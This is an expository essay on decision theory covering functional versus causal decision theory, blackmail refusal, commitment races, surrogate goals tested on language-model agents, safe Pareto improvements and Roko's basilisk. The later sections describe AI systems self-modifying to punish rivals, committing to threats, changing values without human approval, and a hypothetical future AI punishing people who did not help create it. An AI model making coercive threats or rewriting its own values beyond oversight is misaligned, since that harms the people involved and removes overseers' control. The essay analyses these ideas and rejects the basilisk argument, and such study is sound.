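| | You intended to drink | You didn't intend to drink |
|---|---|---|
| You drink | 90 | −10 |
| You don't drink | 100 | 0 |

By the afternoon, you are better off not drinking, whether or not you got the money. Kavka concluded that a rational person would know this at midnight and so couldn't form the intention. The philosopher David Gauthier disagreed. He thought a rational person could sincerely intend to drink and should then do it, because the whole plan leaves them better off. In his view, nobody can get the 100, since a person who was going to back out never had the intention.

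A policy of refusing blackmail is much like this, in that you benefit from being disposed to refuse but lose if you actually have to. But someone who wins the billionaire's money on Gauthier's terms has to drink the toxin every time, whereas a refuser who deals with good predictors rarely has to refuse anyone. The toxin drinker also already has the million, while a refuser who receives a blackmail letter has gained nothing from this blackmailer to offset the loss, because the deterrent has just failed.

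Yudkowsky and Soares agree with Gauthier. They argue that if it is rational to commit yourself to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as though you had. Their example is a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B only if she expects you to leave the $1,000 in box A when you see that both boxes are full. If you do see two full boxes, CDT and EDT recommend taking both, which gives you an extra $1,000. FDT recommends leaving the $1,000, because people who would take it almost always find box B empty.

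Yudkowsky and Soares add that this is the same problem as Parfit's hitchhiker, with the million in place of the rescue and the $1,000 in place of the driver's fee. Many people think you should pay the driver but take both boxes, and they suspect that the wording of the two stories explains the difference. They acknowledge that the hitchhiker's story also raises a moral issue, since someone who doesn't pay betrays a person who saved their life. A critic can therefore explain why paying seems right without accepting FDT.

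### The bomb in the left box

The best-known objection comes from the philosopher William MacAskill. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019), he imagines that you must take one of two open boxes, Left and Right. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. Left contains a bomb that will certainly kill you, painfully, if you take it.

A predictor who died long ago simulated you to predict whether you would take Left or Right. She put a bomb in Left if she predicted Right, and left it empty if she predicted Left. She makes one mistake in a trillion trillion (10^24) cases. In a note, she tells you that she predicted Right and put the bomb in Left. You are the last person in the universe, you are happy, and no one will ever predict your actions again.

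CDT and EDT both recommend paying the $100. FDT recommends taking Left, because if your decision function returned "Left", the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen it, so there would be no bomb and you would keep your $100.

Defenders support this by comparing policies. Let V be the value of your life in dollars. The average costs are:

- Take Left even if you see a bomb: V × 10^−24
- Take Right if you see a bomb: about $100

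Left is the better policy unless V is greater than $10^26. If you value your life at $10 million, the risk from the Left policy costs you $10^−17 on average. People accept much larger risks of death to save $100, for example by driving to a cheaper shop. But the result depends on the predictor's extreme accuracy, and at the same value of life, Right becomes the better policy once she makes more than about one mistake in 100,000.

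*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) endorses taking Left on these grounds. It quotes a reader, Vaniver, who compares MacAskill's objection to mocking plane crash victims for choosing to fly. Flying was a reasonable choice given what the passengers knew, and almost everyone who flies arrives safely.

MacAskill answers that you already know which case you are in. He proposes a principle, Guaranteed Payoffs, that you should choose the act with the highest payoff when you are certain what state the world is in and what each act will bring you. You can see the bomb, whereas the passengers who boarded the plane did not know that it would crash. Critics can agree that Left would be the sensible gamble if you had to choose a box before looking inside.

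Abram Demski, a researcher who commented on a draft of MacAskill's essay, replied that a decision problem includes the process that puts agents into it. MacAskill's description makes it almost impossible for someone who takes Left to meet the bomb. In Demski's view, a person who does meet it has lost a bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one, and the loss doesn't show that the bet was bad. That is true of the bet, but Demski's argument assumes that the agent placed it earlier and has no choice left, while the person MacAskill describes can still take the other box.

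Other readers pointed out that Guaranteed Payoffs also implies that the hitchhiker shouldn't pay the driver, since by then the hitchhiker is safely in town. This seems a better reply, because it gives anyone who thinks the hitchhiker should pay a reason to doubt the principle. It won't persuade a committed follower of CDT, who thinks the hitchhiker should have found a way to make a binding promise and, having reached town without one, has no selfish reason to pay.

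### Could you be the simulation?

Some defenders deny that you know the bomb is real. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) argues that the predictor's simulation of you sees the same boxes and the same note as you do, so you can't tell whether you are the simulation. If you are, taking Left harms no one and leads the predictor to leave the real Left box empty.

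The blogger Bentham's Bulldog gives two answers in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026). First, we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, so you know you aren't it. Second, if you were the simulation and cared only about yourself, you would have no reason to save $100 for someone else. A reader of the 2025 defence added that the predictor might work out what you would do by studying your brain, without running a simulation. FDT would still recommend Left, but you couldn't be a simulation. So the possibility of being simulated can't be what justifies FDT's advice, though it may make the advice easier to accept.

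A second group of replies concerns what the predictor predicted. Armstrong objected that the case is underdefined, because the predictor both forecasts your choice and tells you her forecast. If the simulated version of you saw no bomb, it would take Left, so a bomb in the real box would mean that the predictor had made her rare mistake. Since your reaction to the bomb played no part in her forecast, even a follower of FDT should then take Right. Another reader noted that someone who always did the opposite of what the note predicted would make every honestly reported prediction wrong, so the predictor couldn't both be almost perfect and always leave an honest note.

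These gaps are easy to fill. MacAskill could specify that the predictor forecast what you would do on seeing the bomb and the note, and that she put the bomb in Left only if she expected you to take Right. FDT then recommends Left again, and the original objection still applies.

The two sides seem to disagree partly because they read thought experiments differently. A critic assumes that the story's events are happening. One commenter on *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* explained that a follower of UDT treats the story as an input to the agent's algorithm and asks what the algorithm should return for it. The question makes sense even if the events never happen, because predictors consider such inputs too. Another commenter asked what the story could be about if it wasn't real. A reader commenting on Schwarz's post passed on a similar argument for refusing blackmail, that your decision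 determines whether you are the real victim or only a hypothetical one. Schwarz replied that he was sure he was real and that nothing he did could make him hypothetical.

### Which agents do better?

Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument for FDT is that its followers end up with more utility. Schwarz replies that this depends on whom you compare. Among people who have already received the same blackmail letter, those who pay do better, but refusers may do better over their whole lives because they receive fewer letters. He agrees that FDT's followers may do better over their whole lives among purely selfish agents in a world like ours. But he thinks it's fairer to compare people in the same situation, however they got there, though he admits he can't prove this is the right test.

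Even over whole lives, the result depends on what sort of predictors exist. In a later case, Newcomb's Revenge, Schwarz reverses the usual rewards. A demon predicts what you would do in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, then offers you a new pair of boxes. She puts a million in the opaque one only if you would have taken both boxes in the ordinary problem.

*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* (2026) answers that for every such demon, one can imagine an opposite demon who rewards one-boxers, and the two cancel out. It also argues that a follower of FDT who knew about the vengeful demon would take her into account, and might take both boxes in the ordinary problem too. Neither reply shows that FDT wins in general. The two demons cancel out only if they are equally likely, and FDT gives no way to tell whether they are. Ordinary experience may offer a better argument, since people judge one another's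 character and more often reward those who keep their word than punish them for it. But a follower of CDT can also treat this as a reason to become trustworthy.

Schwarz's Procreation is another case in which FDT seems to do badly. You are deciding whether to have children, knowing that they would make you miserable. You also have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, you would probably not exist, and you would rather be miserable than not exist. So FDT recommends having them, although you already exist and nothing you do can change that. One reader objected that the story leads to a regress, because the same reasoning would have to explain why every earlier generation had children. Schwarz answered that he had not assumed a perfect match between father and child. The case then needs only a strong enough dependence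 between their decisions, and FDT's followers accept that kind of dependence in other cases.

Yudkowsky and Soares ask whether anyone would want to hide the correct decision theory from a beloved daughter for fear that she would do worse by following it. MacAskill replies that the theory he would want his daughter to follow depends on the world she lives in. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would want her to follow something else. Yudkowsky and Soares would call that example unfair because it punishes people for their theory rather than their acts. But MacAskill's broader point doesn't depend on the example. He argues that a disposition can be useful even if some of the acts it produces are irrational, just as a belief can be useful even if it is false.

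### When the threat is deadly

A LessWrong post applies the objection to Mechanical Blackmail, the case from the previous section in which a program will publish a damaging secret unless the victim pays. It replaces the secret with a curse that kills both the blackmailer and the victim unless the victim sends $1,000 within 24 hours. The blackmailer starts the curse only if she predicts the victim will pay. A victim who follows FDT refuses, and both die.

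The post argues that a refuser who dies gains nothing from having been hard to blackmail, and that possible outcomes in which no curse arrived don't help her. A perfect predictor would never threaten someone who would refuse, so the threat's arrival shows that the blackmailer can make mistakes or that the victim was never going to refuse. The post also claims that refusing makes sense only for someone who believes in many real universes and thinks of herself as spread across them. Commenters rightly rejected this claim. FDT uses probabilities to compare policies, and people reason about probabilities every day without believing that every possible outcome happens somewhere.

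One commenter argued that you should refuse when refusing prevents threats. If you are someone who refuses in those cases and a threat reaches you anyway, that suggests the blackmailer's choice never depended on yours, and FDT gives you no reason to refuse such a threat. The commenter compared this to PrudentBot, which defects against a rock with the word "defect" written on it, because the rock isn't responding to anything.

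The inference is sound for someone who really does refuse, but it doesn't always settle what to do. Suppose one blackmailer in a hundred threatens everyone, while the rest read people with 99.9% accuracy and threaten only those they expect to pay. A refuser then receives threats from about 1.1% of blackmailers, and roughly nine in ten of those threats come from the people who threaten everyone. Say the demand is $1,000 and the harm is $10,000. With the letter in her hand, she should expect to save money by paying. But compare the two policies before any letter arrives:

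| Harm if she refuses | Average cost of refusing | Average cost of paying |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $110 | $999 |
| Death, valued at $10 million | $109,900 | $999 |

When the harm is $10,000, refusing is still the better policy. If she paid whenever a letter arrived, because she took its arrival as evidence that the blackmailer was ignoring her policy, blackmailers who predict her accurately would see that she pays and start threatening her. A letter's arrival would then no longer be evidence that its sender ignores her policy. The commenter's reply therefore helps only if she has another way to tell which blackmailers do.

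When the threat is death, paying is better on either view. Even if no blackmailer threatened people indiscriminately, refusing would be the better policy only against a blackmailer who misread fewer than about one person in 10,000. Followers of FDT and their critics should therefore give the same advice about most deadly threats, and disagree only about those from predictors more accurate than any known person.

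Another commenter gave a reason for refusing that is compatible with any decision theory. Someone who pays to save their life shows the blackmailer that they will pay, and the next demand may be for everything they own. This is often a good reason to resist, though the victim has to weigh it against the chance of dying now. Schwarz excluded this reason from his example by having the blackmailer make only one demand.

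### Reading the theory as advice about commitments

Both sides agree that you should often bind yourself to refuse, if you can, before a capable blackmailer studies you. A possible compromise, then, is to use FDT and its relatives to decide which commitments to make, and CDT to decide which act is best once you are in a situation.

MacAskill proposes something close to this, which he calls global CDT. It applies one standard, the best expected causal effects, separately to acts, rules, characters and anything else people can evaluate. It can therefore recommend becoming someone who refuses blackmail and still count paying as the better act when a letter arrives. He compares this to chess, where checkmate decides who wins but players do better by following rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out early, than by thinking only about checkmate. In his view, Yudkowsky and Soares mostly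 describe a good procedure for an agent to run, so they shouldn't present FDT as a rival to theories that judge acts.

Some people sympathetic to FDT have gone further and suggested making one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to commit to beforehand. Someone who had made this commitment would take Left in MacAskill's case in order to keep it, and could still agree with the critics that the act itself was terrible. This makes FDT's advice easier to understand without claiming that a choice can affect the past, but it gives up several things that FDT's creators wanted.

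This reading no longer gives everyone a reason to refuse. A person who has never thought about blackmail before the first letter arrives has made no commitment, so the reading gives them the same advice as CDT, which is to pay. FDT was supposed to recommend refusing in that case too.

It also gives up some protection against people who have already made their predictions. As in Retro Blackmail, a follower of CDT sees no point in committing itself against someone whose forecast is based on an old copy of it. Yudkowsky and Soares think a theory can't be the right account of rationality if its followers would choose to replace it, as CDT's would, though some causal theorists see nothing wrong with followers replacing their theory.

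The compromise also depends on being able to make lasting commitments. A commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* doubts that people usually can. If you resolve tonight to wash the dishes tomorrow, you will still have to decide tomorrow, and your resolution will be only a recommendation from your past self. A program may be able to bind itself more firmly. But if a person can still pay when the letter comes, and sees that paying is now better, the commitment reading gives them no reason to refuse.

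The main practical advantage of choosing in advance is that it prompts people to consider what their commitment should cover. Instead of committing to always pay or never pay, they could commit to refusing demands from people who know them well and would lose by carrying out the threat, but remain free to pay a stranger with a gun.

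## What happens when both sides commit?

A threatener can commit in advance just as a victim can. The Countess escapes blackmail if the Baron adjusts to her policy of refusing, but he could commit to threatening her and carrying out the threat whatever her policy is. If she foresees this and adjusts to him, she pays. If neither adjusts, she refuses, he carries out the threat, and both suffer. The Baron therefore has an argument for threatening that parallels the Countess's argument for refusing, and each wants the other to adjust.

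### Schelling on binding oneself

The economist Thomas Schelling studied contests like this in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), a book about bargaining and nuclear deterrence. He showed that people can often gain by giving up options or information. Suppose two parachutists land far apart in the mountains and have to meet. If one has a radio that can send but not receive, she can announce where she is and sit down, and the other has to do all the climbing. So she would gain by breaking a working receiver. Likewise, a firm can gain by handing the debts it is owed to a collecting agency, because it can then no longer hear its debtors' pleas.

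Potential victims can use the same method. Schelling noted that a severe and certain penalty for paying blackmail can protect people from blackmailers. But a commitment with vague limits is weak, because when it is time to act, both sides would rather agree that nobody has crossed the line than suffer the consequences.

He also distinguished threats that leave the final decision to the other side from threats that the person making them must carry out. If I park across the road, you decide whether we collide. If you drive at me and threaten to hit me unless I move, the decision is still yours, so to commit yourself you have to make sure you can't stop. This gives a victim who refuses some practical advantage, since refusing usually means doing nothing, while the blackmailer has to guarantee that he will act. The victim loses that advantage if the blackmailer has a program that nobody can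 stop.

Decision theory itself doesn't favour the victim. One commenter on Samin's *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (2024) pointed out that victim and threatener face the same choice, between a strategy that depends on the other side's and one that doesn't. Victims might have an advantage because they can cooperate with each other against threateners, but the commenter thought other considerations could favour the threateners.

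### Chicken

Two drivers head straight for each other, and each can dare (keep going) or swerve. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, use these payoffs, your own first:

| | The other dares | The other swerves |
|---|---|---|
| You dare | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| You swerve | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

Unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, your best choice depends on what the other driver does. If they are going to swerve, you should dare, and if they are going to dare, you should swerve.

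Suppose you throw your steering wheel out of the window and the other driver sees it. They can get −9 by daring or 1 by swerving, so they swerve and you get 5. If they throw theirs out at the same moment, you both get −9.

Let c be the chance that the other driver is also committing, without waiting to see what you do. If you commit, you get 5 when they wait and −9 when they have committed too, which averages 5 − 14c. If you wait, you get 1 when they have committed and, say, 3 when they have also waited, which averages 3 − 2c. Committing is better if c is below 1/6, so two drivers who each put the chance at 10% will both commit and crash.

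A follower of TDT who plays against an exact copy avoids this. Both run the same computation, so they either both dare or both swerve, and each gets 3 if both swerve. But a blackmailer and a victim are in different positions, and two AI systems from different developers may reason differently. An agent that assumes its own policy is fixed first and the other side responds to it does well only if the other side doesn't make the same assumption about itself.

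### Commitment races

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo described the general problem in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). His argument concerns agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care whether someone created their present options by bullying them. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Such an agent will threaten anyone it expects to give in without retaliating.
2. It will also give in to credible threats, unless this would damage its reputation too much.
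3. An agent that commits first can therefore largely control what the other does.
4. So each agent wants to commit before it learns what the other has committed to.
5. The earlier it commits, the less it knows about the other agent and about which commitments are wise.

A commitment can come "first" without being made earlier in time, because an agent gives in to the commitments it has learned about by the time it chooses, and it can learn about them by prediction as well as by observation. This makes thinking risky. If you work out that your opponent will never back down, you will want to back down, and an opponent who can predict your reasoning will count on it. An agent can avoid this by becoming updateless early, which Kokotajlo compares to making a large number of commitments at once. But no real agent can work out all the consequences of its policy beforehand, so it has to decide when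 to stop thinking and commit. All the agents would benefit if everyone thought for longer, but each gains by stopping a little sooner than the others.

In his example, two AI systems think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to resist and heavily punish bullies. One counts any demand for more than its share under the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other does the same with the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Both are respectable rules for dividing gains: Nash's maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, while Kalai and Smorodinsky's gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

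The rules can disagree even in simple cases. Suppose two agents are dividing $10 and one of them has no use for more than $5. Nash's rule gives each of them $5. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule gives about $3.33 to the agent with limited needs and $6.67 to the other, so that each gets two-thirds of the most it could use. If each agent insists on the rule that favours it, their demands add up to $11.67, and each regards the other as a bully. In Kokotajlo's story, the two systems meet years later and can't avoid an all-out war.

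One objection is that capable agents would see this coming, but Kokotajlo replies that the race pushes them to commit while they are less wise than they will later be. To the objection that ruinous threats are fairly rare among people, he answers that an AI, unlike a person, can bind itself by changing its code, and that it may have less to fear from retaliation or a bad reputation. He isn't certain that the problem is serious. But when he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless, and he later wrote that he was glad he "couldn't actually commit to anything then".

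The problem can arise even when neither agent is foolish or greedy. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, gives a similar example in *CLR's safe Pareto improvements research agenda* (2026). Two AIs can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before either finds out.

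*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed that an agent could resist this pressure by not simulating the other side until it had committed. Within days, its writer reported a potentially fatal flaw and no longer thought that avoiding simulation was enough, but still thought the proposal might stop a small overlap between two demands from turning into a disaster.

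### Accepting unfair offers some of the time

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split $10 and a responder accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A follower of CDT accepts $1, since $1 is better than nothing, and a proposer who knows this offers $1.

A responder could adopt a policy of rejecting anything under $9, and a CDT proposer who foresees this would offer $9. If both players choose policies this way, neither can commit "logically first", and the LessWrong article *ultimatum game* calls the result "precommitment warfare".

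Yudkowsky's suggested remedy is to accept unfair offers with a probability that leaves the proposer no gain from making them. If $5 is fair and the proposer wants to keep k dollars, where k is more than 5, the responder accepts with a probability just under 5/k:

| Offer | Proposer keeps | Chance of acceptance | Proposer's average | Responder's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $5 | 100% | $5 | $5 |
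| $4 | $6 | just under 5/6 (83%) | just under $5 | about $3.33 |
| $3 | $7 | just under 5/7 (71%) | just under $5 | about $2.14 |
| $1 | $9 | just under 5/9 (56%) | just under $5 | about $0.56 |

A proposer who knows the policy does best by offering $5. Always accepting would invite low offers, while always rejecting anything under $5 would leave both players with nothing if one of them thought $4.99 was fair. A commenter on Samin's post suggested a simpler rule in which the probability of accepting equals the share offered. This also makes $5 the proposer's best offer, but the responder would turn down half of all fair offers.

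People behave a little like this. In one experiment reported in the article, responders accepted offers of $5 in 96% of cases, $4 in 79% and $3 in 45%. Proposers therefore averaged $4.80, $4.74 and $3.15 respectively. Responders punish very low offers more severely than Yudkowsky's rule prescribes, which may make sense if some other responders accept almost anything.

The proposer can use the same rule against a responder who demands too much. If someone builds a robot that rejects anything under $9, the proposer can offer $9 at most 55% of the time, so that the robot averages no more than $4.95. Otherwise, people would have a reason to build such robots. Businesses do something similar to building one when they assign complaints to staff who have no authority to offer refunds. But the proposer must be able to tell that somebody built the robot to influence people like them. A farmer shouldn't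 reject a harvest for being unfairly small, because nobody designed the field to influence farmers.

Samin extends the rule to threats. Suppose a threatener demands $1,000 from you and, if you refuse, will do you $10,000 of harm at a loss of $2,000 to themselves. If you pay with a probability just under two-thirds, the threat earns nothing on average, so a threatener who can predict your policy has no reason to make it. If someone makes the threat anyway, you lose about $4,000 on average, compared with $10,000 if you always refuse, but you still suffer the harm about a third of the time.

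The rule requires a lot of shared knowledge. The other side has to know your policy before it acts and believe that you will leave your answer to chance. You have to know what the other side gains and loses, which a threatener has an incentive to misreport. You also need to know whether an offer is final. A proposer who always offers $1 first, then $5 if that is refused, averages about $7.20, because the first offer succeeds more than half the time and the fair one is still available afterwards. The responder could refuse to consider a second offer, but that would lose deals with people who changed their offer because they had learned something new.

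Yudkowsky's first version of the idea, in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, assumed a "magical" definition of a fair outcome. Two agents with different definitions can both use the rule, but their disagreement reduces their expected gains. If the proposer sincerely believes that $8 is its fair share, the responder rejects the split more than 37% of the time, and both then get nothing. Some waste may be unavoidable, since Armstrong had proved that no bargaining solution can both capture all the available gains and give agents no reason to misrepresent what they want.

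The standard of fairness also has to come from outside the game. *Isn't it a threat to reject unfair offers in the ultimatum*, a LessWrong post, points out that a responder who says "offer me $5 or we both get nothing" is making what looks exactly like a threat. Carrying it out would hurt both players, and making it benefits the responder only if the proposer gives in. So a proposer who never gives in to threats should ignore it and offer $1. Commenters answered that insisting on a fair share isn't a threat, but the payoffs alone can't show what is fair. When two people divide apples, for example, one can double all the numbers in his utility function without changing his preferences, then claim that each apple matters twice as much to him.

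Samin thinks the rule makes commitment races unlikely among capable agents, since nobody gains by committing to threaten someone who uses it. The 2026 agenda replies that this assumes the threatener knows about the rule. A threatener may have committed earlier, when it expected its victim to follow some other policy. This objection seems strong, because agents in a commitment race commit before they know the other side's policy. Nobody has derived the rule from TDT or its successors either, and *ultimatum game* says nobody has produced a formal solution from any plausible theory.

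### Surrogate goals

Another approach is to accept that some threats will be made and carried out, and to try to make them less destructive. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces surrogate goals to unpublished work by Oesterheld in 2016. Tobias Baumann coined the name the following year, and Yudkowsky independently thought of something similar.

A surrogate goal, described in the section on refusing blackmail, gives threateners something harmless to threaten. For example, Alice might threaten to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless his AI agent withdraws from a market. If the agent minds just as much when Alice burns $100, she can threaten to do that instead, at the same cost to herself.

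*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* tested whether language models can behave this way in 101 scenarios. The most reliable methods were training the model on examples and splitting the task into three separate prompts. In the second method, the model first decides whether a threat targets the surrogate goal. If so, it rewrites the threat as an ordinary one. It then answers the rewritten threat in a fresh conversation that doesn't mention surrogate goals, so knowing that the original threat is harmless can't affect its answer. Simply instructing the model to adopt the goal worked much less well.

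The three-prompt method also had the fewest side effects on the model's other behaviour. Side effects matter because an agent shouldn't, for example, spend its owner's money to stop an artist from burning banknotes. The experimenters trained GPT-3.5 in 2024, so their results show that the idea can be put into practice but are weak evidence of how well current models would do it. They also had to adjust their prompts because some models never gave in to threats, which would have made the test trivial, and others gave in even to pointless threats.

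The method requires Alice to believe in the new goal, and it may also depend on timing. The 2026 agenda argues that surrogate goals probably work only if an agent adopts them before making other bargaining commitments, which could create a new reason to hurry. A safety rule could also prevent an AI from adopting a surrogate goal, if developers forbid it to change its values without human approval and no humans are left to ask.

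### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) call a change safe if it is sure to leave nobody worse off, no matter how the parties would otherwise have bargained.

In their main example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each appoints an expert to decide whether to demand it. If both countries raise armies, the payoffs are:

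| | The other demands | The other refrains |
|---|---|---|
| You demand | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| You refrain | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If neither raises an army, the payoffs are the same, except that conflicting demands give each country 1 instead of leading to war. But a country with an army can invade one without, gaining 5 while the victim loses 5. Each country therefore raises an army whatever it expects the other to do.

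The safe improvement is for both countries to tell their experts not to raise an army and to treat conflicting demands as if the result were worth −3. The experts then face a game with the same numbers as before, so they should make the same demands. But if the demands conflict, the countries get a harmless dispute instead of a war. Each country's instructions apply only if the other has given the same ones, because otherwise the other could send an army.

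Suppose each expert demands the desert with probability 1/4, the game's only symmetric equilibrium. The chance of war would then be 1 in 16, and each country's average payoff would be 0.75, compared with 1 under the new instructions. The argument's main attraction, though, is that it doesn't depend on this estimate. The countries don't have to predict what the experts will do or agree on who deserves the desert.

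Two drivers in a game of chicken could agree to toss a coin to decide who swerves, but a driver who expects the other to swerve anyway would refuse. Sauerberg and Oesterheld add that each driver has a reason to say they expect this, whether or not they really do.

Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the experts never choose an option that is worse than another in every case, and that they play any two games with the same structure in the same way. The countries must also be able to see each other's instructions and trust that the experts will follow them.

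*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) applies the idea to programs that can read each other's code. Each program first bargains as it otherwise would. If the result is conflict and the other program is of the same kind, both propose a better outcome and accept it if their proposals match. Under certain conditions, each agent has its own reason to use such a program and does at least as well as if it had conceded everything the other demanded.

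Sauerberg and Oesterheld found a way to improve even the game of chicken above. The drivers agree that each will secretly write "dare" or "swerve", and binding commitments then determine what they do. If both write "dare", both actually swerve, which is worth 6 in total, and then they pay 24 to an outsider. Each ends up with −9, as in a crash, so their incentives are the same as in the original game.

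The drivers gain by selling the outsider the right to this payment beforehand. If each writes "dare" with probability 1/6, as in the game's mixed equilibrium, the right is worth 24/36, or two-thirds of a point. If they sell it for that price and split the money, each driver is a third of a point better off, whatever they then write. The scheme requires utility that people can transfer like money, commitments that hold even when a driver owes a large sum, and a buyer who can't influence the game.

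They also generated 50,000 random two-player games for each size from three to nine options per player. Letting the players pay each other made safe improvements much more common and more valuable. But the players often preferred different improvements, which Oesterheld and Conitzer had called the selection problem. This can bring back a milder version of the original dispute, though players who failed to agree would only return to the game they already faced.

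A larger worry is that agents will demand more once conflict is less harmful to them, much as people with insurance may take more risks. If an agent expects a safe improvement to protect it, it may raise its original demand from 60% to 80%. The other side will foresee this and may refuse to take part. The 2026 agenda considers two conditions that could prevent this. An agent's demands could be independent of whether the other side takes part, or of whether the agent expects the other side to take part. It is an open question which condition the other side would insist on.

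The original argument also has a gap. It compares the new instructions only with telling the experts to play the real game as well as they can. A country might otherwise have given its expert different instructions, such as never to back down, and the proof doesn't show that both countries do better than they would have in that case. DiGiovanni and colleagues try to close the gap by starting from whatever programs the agents would otherwise have used.

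### Commitments that stay open to new ideas

An agent could also commit in a way that lets it correct some of its mistakes. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) describes an agent that keeps its commitments when it learns which of the possibilities it had considered is true. But when it discovers a possibility it had not considered, it revises its original probabilities to include that possibility and asks which policy it should have chosen from the start.

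In the counterfactual mugging, this agent still pays after the coin lands tails, because it knew the coin could land either way. In Chicken, however, a driver might commit to daring without considering that the other driver might commit too. When she realises that this was possible, she decides she should have put the chance at one in three. By the earlier formulas, committing would then have been worth about 0.33 and waiting about 2.33, so she gives up her commitment, if she still can, and swerves when she sees that the other driver has committed.

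This would help the two AI systems with different ideas of bullying, provided that neither had considered that the other might sincerely use a different rule. It wouldn't help if they had considered this and thought it unlikely, because learning that an unlikely possibility is true doesn't release an agent from its commitment. The two cases may be hard to tell apart, since an agent may have thought vaguely about "unreasonable opponents" without imagining the one it meets. The agent also has to decide what probability it should have given to a possibility it hadn't thought of, and there is no agreed way to do that.

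An agent like this is easier to exploit. Someone who wants it to back down can tell it about a kind of opponent it had never imagined, then become that opponent. *Open-minded updatelessness* accepts this but argues that the agent loses nothing by its own revised standard, since it follows the policy it would have chosen had it known of such opponents. This answer is consistent, but it gives up some of the protection against exploitation that made updatelessness attractive. If the agent's revised policy is to give in to opponents who never back down, others again have a reason to become such opponents before it has thought of them.

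## Can an AI that does not yet exist blackmail you?

An AI that does not yet exist cannot blackmail you. Some people have worried that a future AI might punish them for failing to help create it, and that just hearing of the idea put them in danger. Such a threat could work only if you could predict that AI's decisions very accurately, and nobody can. The AI would also gain nothing by threatening someone who ignores the threat. You don't have to master decision theory or resolve every point below to be safe.

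### Blackmail without a message

In acausal blackmail, the hostile counterpart of acausal trade, the victim works out for herself that some agent would punish her unless she did what it wanted. She receives no demand, as she would in ordinary blackmail. The agent, in turn, works out that she would reason this way. The threat exists only if each can model the other well enough for the victim's choice to depend on the agent's policy.

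LessWrong's *Roko’s basilisk* gives the example of Alice, who lives now, and Bob, a program that will run only later. Bob is programmed to do things Alice likes if she left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes otherwise. Because Alice has read his code and is certain that he will exist, she has a reason to leave the money, even though he can't send her a message.

Whether Bob would behave like this depends on his decision theory. If he follows CDT, he sees that Alice has already chosen, so he won't spend anything on punishing her choice. Alice can see this in his code and keep her money. If he follows TDT or UDT, he may treat her accurate model of him as another instance of his own computation. A different output would then have changed her prediction and therefore her choice.

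This resembles Newcomb's problem with Bob as the player and Alice as the predictor. Bob gets the money only if Alice predicts that he would punish her for keeping it. If her prediction doesn't depend on what he would do, he gains nothing by being a program that punishes.

### Roko's argument

On 23 July 2010, a LessWrong contributor called Roko applied this idea to "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's proposed goal for a superintelligent AI. An AI with this goal would act on what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought more carefully. Roko's argument runs roughly as follows:

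1. People may succeed in building such an AI.
2. It would save many lives, so by its own values it would have been better for people to build it sooner.
3. It would follow a decision theory like TDT, so it might adopt a policy because of the policy's effect on people who predicted it before the AI existed.
4. Some people alive now can predict that it would punish anyone who knew about threats to humanity's survival but gave less than all their disposable income to reducing them.
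5. Expecting this punishment would make them give more.
6. The AI would count the lives saved as worth more than the suffering of the people it punished.
7. It would therefore punish them, and especially those who had considered this argument, because they were in the best position to predict it.

If someone had died by then, the AI might punish a simulation of them instead.

*A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (2015) points out that Roko was arguing against building such an AI. Many retellings instead present his argument as an appeal for donations. When a commenter said that threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to the institute's gates, Roko agreed and sided with the mob. He wanted researchers to choose a goal that would not let an AI use such threats. He also suggested that worried donors could escape the threat by buying a lottery ticket and resolving to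 donate any winnings. This relied on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, under which some version of the donor would win.

Later versions do not assume that the AI is benevolent. *Roko’s basilisk may work on humans* (2026), a post by a LessWrong user who fears the idea, considers an AI that simply wants to exist in as many possible worlds as it can.

### Why the argument fails

Humanity's considered values seem unlikely to favour torturing people for giving too little to charity. Yudkowsky put the chance of a benevolent AI doing this at about zero, according to *Roko's basilisk*, an article on RationalWiki, which is critical of LessWrong. He added that he would have built a different AI if he had expected a design to do this. This is a good answer to Roko's version, but it doesn't cover an AI whose only goal is to exist. The other objections apply to both.

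**Punishing people later can't change the past.** Once the AI exists, people have already helped or failed to help, so an AI that follows CDT has no reason to punish them. Neither does one that follows EDT, because it already knows what they did. Even an AI that follows TDT will leave them alone if it takes everything it has observed as given. The argument works only if the AI reasons more like a follower of UDT or FDT, choosing the policy that would have been best before it knew whether people had helped.

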